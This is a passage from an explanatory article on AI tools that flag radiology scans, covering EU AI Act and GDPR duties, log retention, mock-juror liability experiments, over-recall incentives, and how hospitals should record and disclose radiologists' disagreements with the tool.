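| Oversight | Design the tool so that people can interpret and override its output | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
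| Images | Specify, when appropriate, what input the tool needs | Make sure that the images it controls suit the tool's purpose |
| Risks | Describe foreseeable risks | Monitor the tool, report serious incidents at once, and suspend the tool if it may present a risk |
| Logs | Explain how to collect, store and interpret them, where relevant | Keep them for an appropriate period of at least six months |

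Six months is too short a time to keep screening logs. Many interval cancers appear a year or more after the screening examination, and Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers in their study. If a hospital deletes its logs after six months, it can't check whether the flags its readers rejected were correct.

### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it usually won't cover a flag on a scan. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies only when a decision relies on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Most flagging tools are instead high-risk because they are medical devices under Annex I. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system also covers only Annex III systems.

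Triage software may be an exception. Annex III, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and under the 2026 regulation, a product can fall under both annexes. A tool that reorders a queue of emergency brain scans does something similar, although it ranks images rather than patients. Courts or regulators will have to decide whether it counts as a triage system. Even if it does, the hospital would have to explain only the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It could tell a patient that software had placed the scan low in the queue and that no doctor opened it for an hour, without describing what the network computed.

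The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might also give patients a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc derives this right from Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(1) and considers Article 86 of the AI Act relevant only where they do not apply. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so the right normally doesn't apply if a radiologist reads the scan and makes the decision.

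The radiologist's involvement has to be real, though. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court might reason similarly about a hospital whose radiologists approve the tool's results without looking at the images, but the case did not concern medicine. The right is more likely to apply when software rules out disease and nobody reads the scan.

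### How mock jurors judge a missed flag

Malpractice cases often take years, and many end in private settlements, so researchers have studied liability by asking members of the public to judge invented cases. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, an error that seriously harmed the patient. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The lead author was Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with kept and deleted AI results (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

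The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. Some read that the radiologist had not used AI, others that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and others that the AI had found it. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had found the brain bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, it reports 78.7% and 63.5%.

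The podcast Code & Cure, in *Using AI Can Make You Look More Guilty In Court*, reports that when the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, participants judged the radiologist about as harshly as when no AI was involved. Using AI could therefore make a radiologist's legal position worse but not better.

Some of the extra blame may be fair, since a radiologist who has received a warning has more reason to look closely. But the participants knew the warning was right, and the radiologist in the story did not. A radiologist who rejects flags every day cannot predict which rejection will lead to a court case.

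Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told about the AI's errors, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the same effect. When they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. With many real tools, a far larger share of flags are false. In the earlier screening example, about 14 of every 15 flags are false, and only about one in 88 of the flags the radiologist rejects is right. Jurors who heard such figures might be even more lenient, but the experiment did not test that.

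A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of reading matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 participants each read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. In one, the AI flagged the scan, and the radiologist then read it once and found no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result and found no bleed either time. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read twice.

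If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The difference is another reason to have the radiologist read the images before seeing the AI's flags, although more than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who had done so.

Both experiments are evidence of how potential jurors react to AI, but they cannot predict how often radiologists will lose in court. Participants judged a short written story, while a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the evidence. Both experiments also took place in the United States, and in many other countries judges decide such cases.

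### The incentive to recall too many people

Radiologists may respond to this risk by following flags they don't believe. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that they may decide that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then have needless tests and worry, and everyone pays for the tests. Two radiologists in the Munich aneurysm study had described the same pressure.

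A small change in a radiologist's attitude to missed cancers can have a large effect on who is recalled. In the earlier screening example, the average rejected flag carries a cancer risk of 1.1%, which is below the programme's recall threshold of about 2%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer feel as bad as 150 needless recalls instead of 50, the threshold drops to 1 in 151, or about 0.7%, and the radiologist recalls women whose flags carry that 1.1% risk.

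If every radiologist did this, the programme would recall another 9,532 of every 100,000 women screened. Of these, 108 would have cancer and 9,424 would not, or about 87 healthy women for each woman with cancer. This would protect the radiologists, but the programme had already judged so many needless recalls unacceptable.

### Why hospitals should still keep records

Deleting the AI's output once the radiologist has finished could reduce the pressure, and seemed to help slightly in the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. A radiologist might reasonably prefer deletion, since a lawyer could not then point to a flag that turned out to be right.

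The case for keeping the output is stronger. Information about false alarms made mock jurors more lenient, and a hospital can provide its own figures only if it has kept the flags and followed up the patients. Suppose a radiologist rejects 1,000 flags in a year and 11 of those patients turn out to have cancer. Complete records allow the hospital to show that the radiologist was right 989 times, when a jury may otherwise hear about only one of the 11 missed cancers. The times of the two readings can also show that the radiologist examined the scan before and after the flag appeared.

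Deleting the logs would harm patients too, because a patient with a missed cancer could not find out whether the hospital had received a warning. The hospital would lose the record of overrides that the law firm DLA Piper recommends keeping and analysing. In the EU, deleting logs immediately would also conflict with Article 26 once it applies to medical devices.

Nobody has yet tested whether a written reason for rejecting a flag makes jurors more lenient. A specific reason, such as "continues as a vessel on slices 112 to 118", seems likely to help. A stock phrase that appears in every record could make them harsher, because it suggests that the radiologist didn't look.

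### What to put in a disagreement record

A record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the radiologist saw and decided. The software can fill in most of it:

- the examination, the scanner, and the tool's name, version and operating point
- the output exactly as the radiologist saw it, including any score, or a note that the tool raised no flag or failed to analyse the scan
- the radiologist's opinion before seeing the output, if the radiologist read first, and the times of both readings
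- the final decision, and whether the radiologist saw nothing, saw something harmless, or disagreed only about what to do next
- the reason, in a few words
- any second opinion, the follow-up plan and the name of the person responsible for arranging it
- the eventual result, such as a biopsy or a later scan

The software version matters because an update can change which lesions the tool flags. RSNA has asked the FDA to make companies publish the history of every change and give hospitals long-term access to old versions. A hospital could then rerun a disputed scan on the same version.

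For the patient in the emergency department, the radiologist's part of the note might read, "First reading normal. After flag: 7 mm solid nodule, right lung, not a vessel. No earlier scan. No sign of infection. CT in 6 months, chest clinic to arrange." This takes less than a minute. If a tool marks several harmless vessels on each scan, the radiologist needs something quicker, such as a single key for "vessel". Radiologists should write longer notes only for flags that could have changed the patient's care.

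Different people need different parts of the record. The doctor treating the patient needs the radiology report, which should describe any finding that remains uncertain and recommend what to do about it. A list of every dismissed mark would only distract the doctor. The person who monitors the tool needs all the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. The maker needs examples of the tool's errors with the patients' names removed, and regulators need to hear about serious incidents.

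Managers should not judge a radiologist by individual disagreements, because radiologists who expect punishment will stop recording them or start agreeing with the tool. But a hospital shouldn't promise that the records will stay private. Patients in the EU can ask for a copy of their personal data, and courts elsewhere may order a hospital to hand records over. Hospitals need local legal advice before they design the system.

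### What to tell the patient

The AI Act will not usually require European hospitals to tell patients about a flagging tool, and US hospitals should check the law in their own state. Hospitals have a good ethical reason to tell patients anyway, as Ploug and Holm recommend. The appointment letter can say, "Software marks possible abnormalities on your scan, and a radiologist checks the images and makes the decision." If the hospital uses software to rule out disease, that sentence would be false for some patients, so the letter should explain that a person might not look at the scan and tell patients how to ask for a human reading.

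Patients don't need to hear about every flag that a radiologist confidently dismissed. Telling them that the software flagged what turned out to be a blood vessel could cause worry and lead to requests for needless scans. They should hear about a disagreement when it leaves real doubt or affects their options. The doctor should then explain the finding, the approximate risk and the choices, and can mention the AI as the reason for the second look. The patient with the seven-millimetre nodule could hear: "The software flagged a small spot that I missed. Most spots like this are harmless, but I recommend another scan in six months to see whether it has grown."

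If a radiologist rejected a flag and the marked spot later proved to be cancer, the doctor should also tell the patient that the software had marked it, why the radiologist dismissed it, and whether finding the cancer earlier would probably have changed the treatment. Patients can't judge whether they received proper care, or decide whether to make a complaint, if the hospital doesn't mention the flag.
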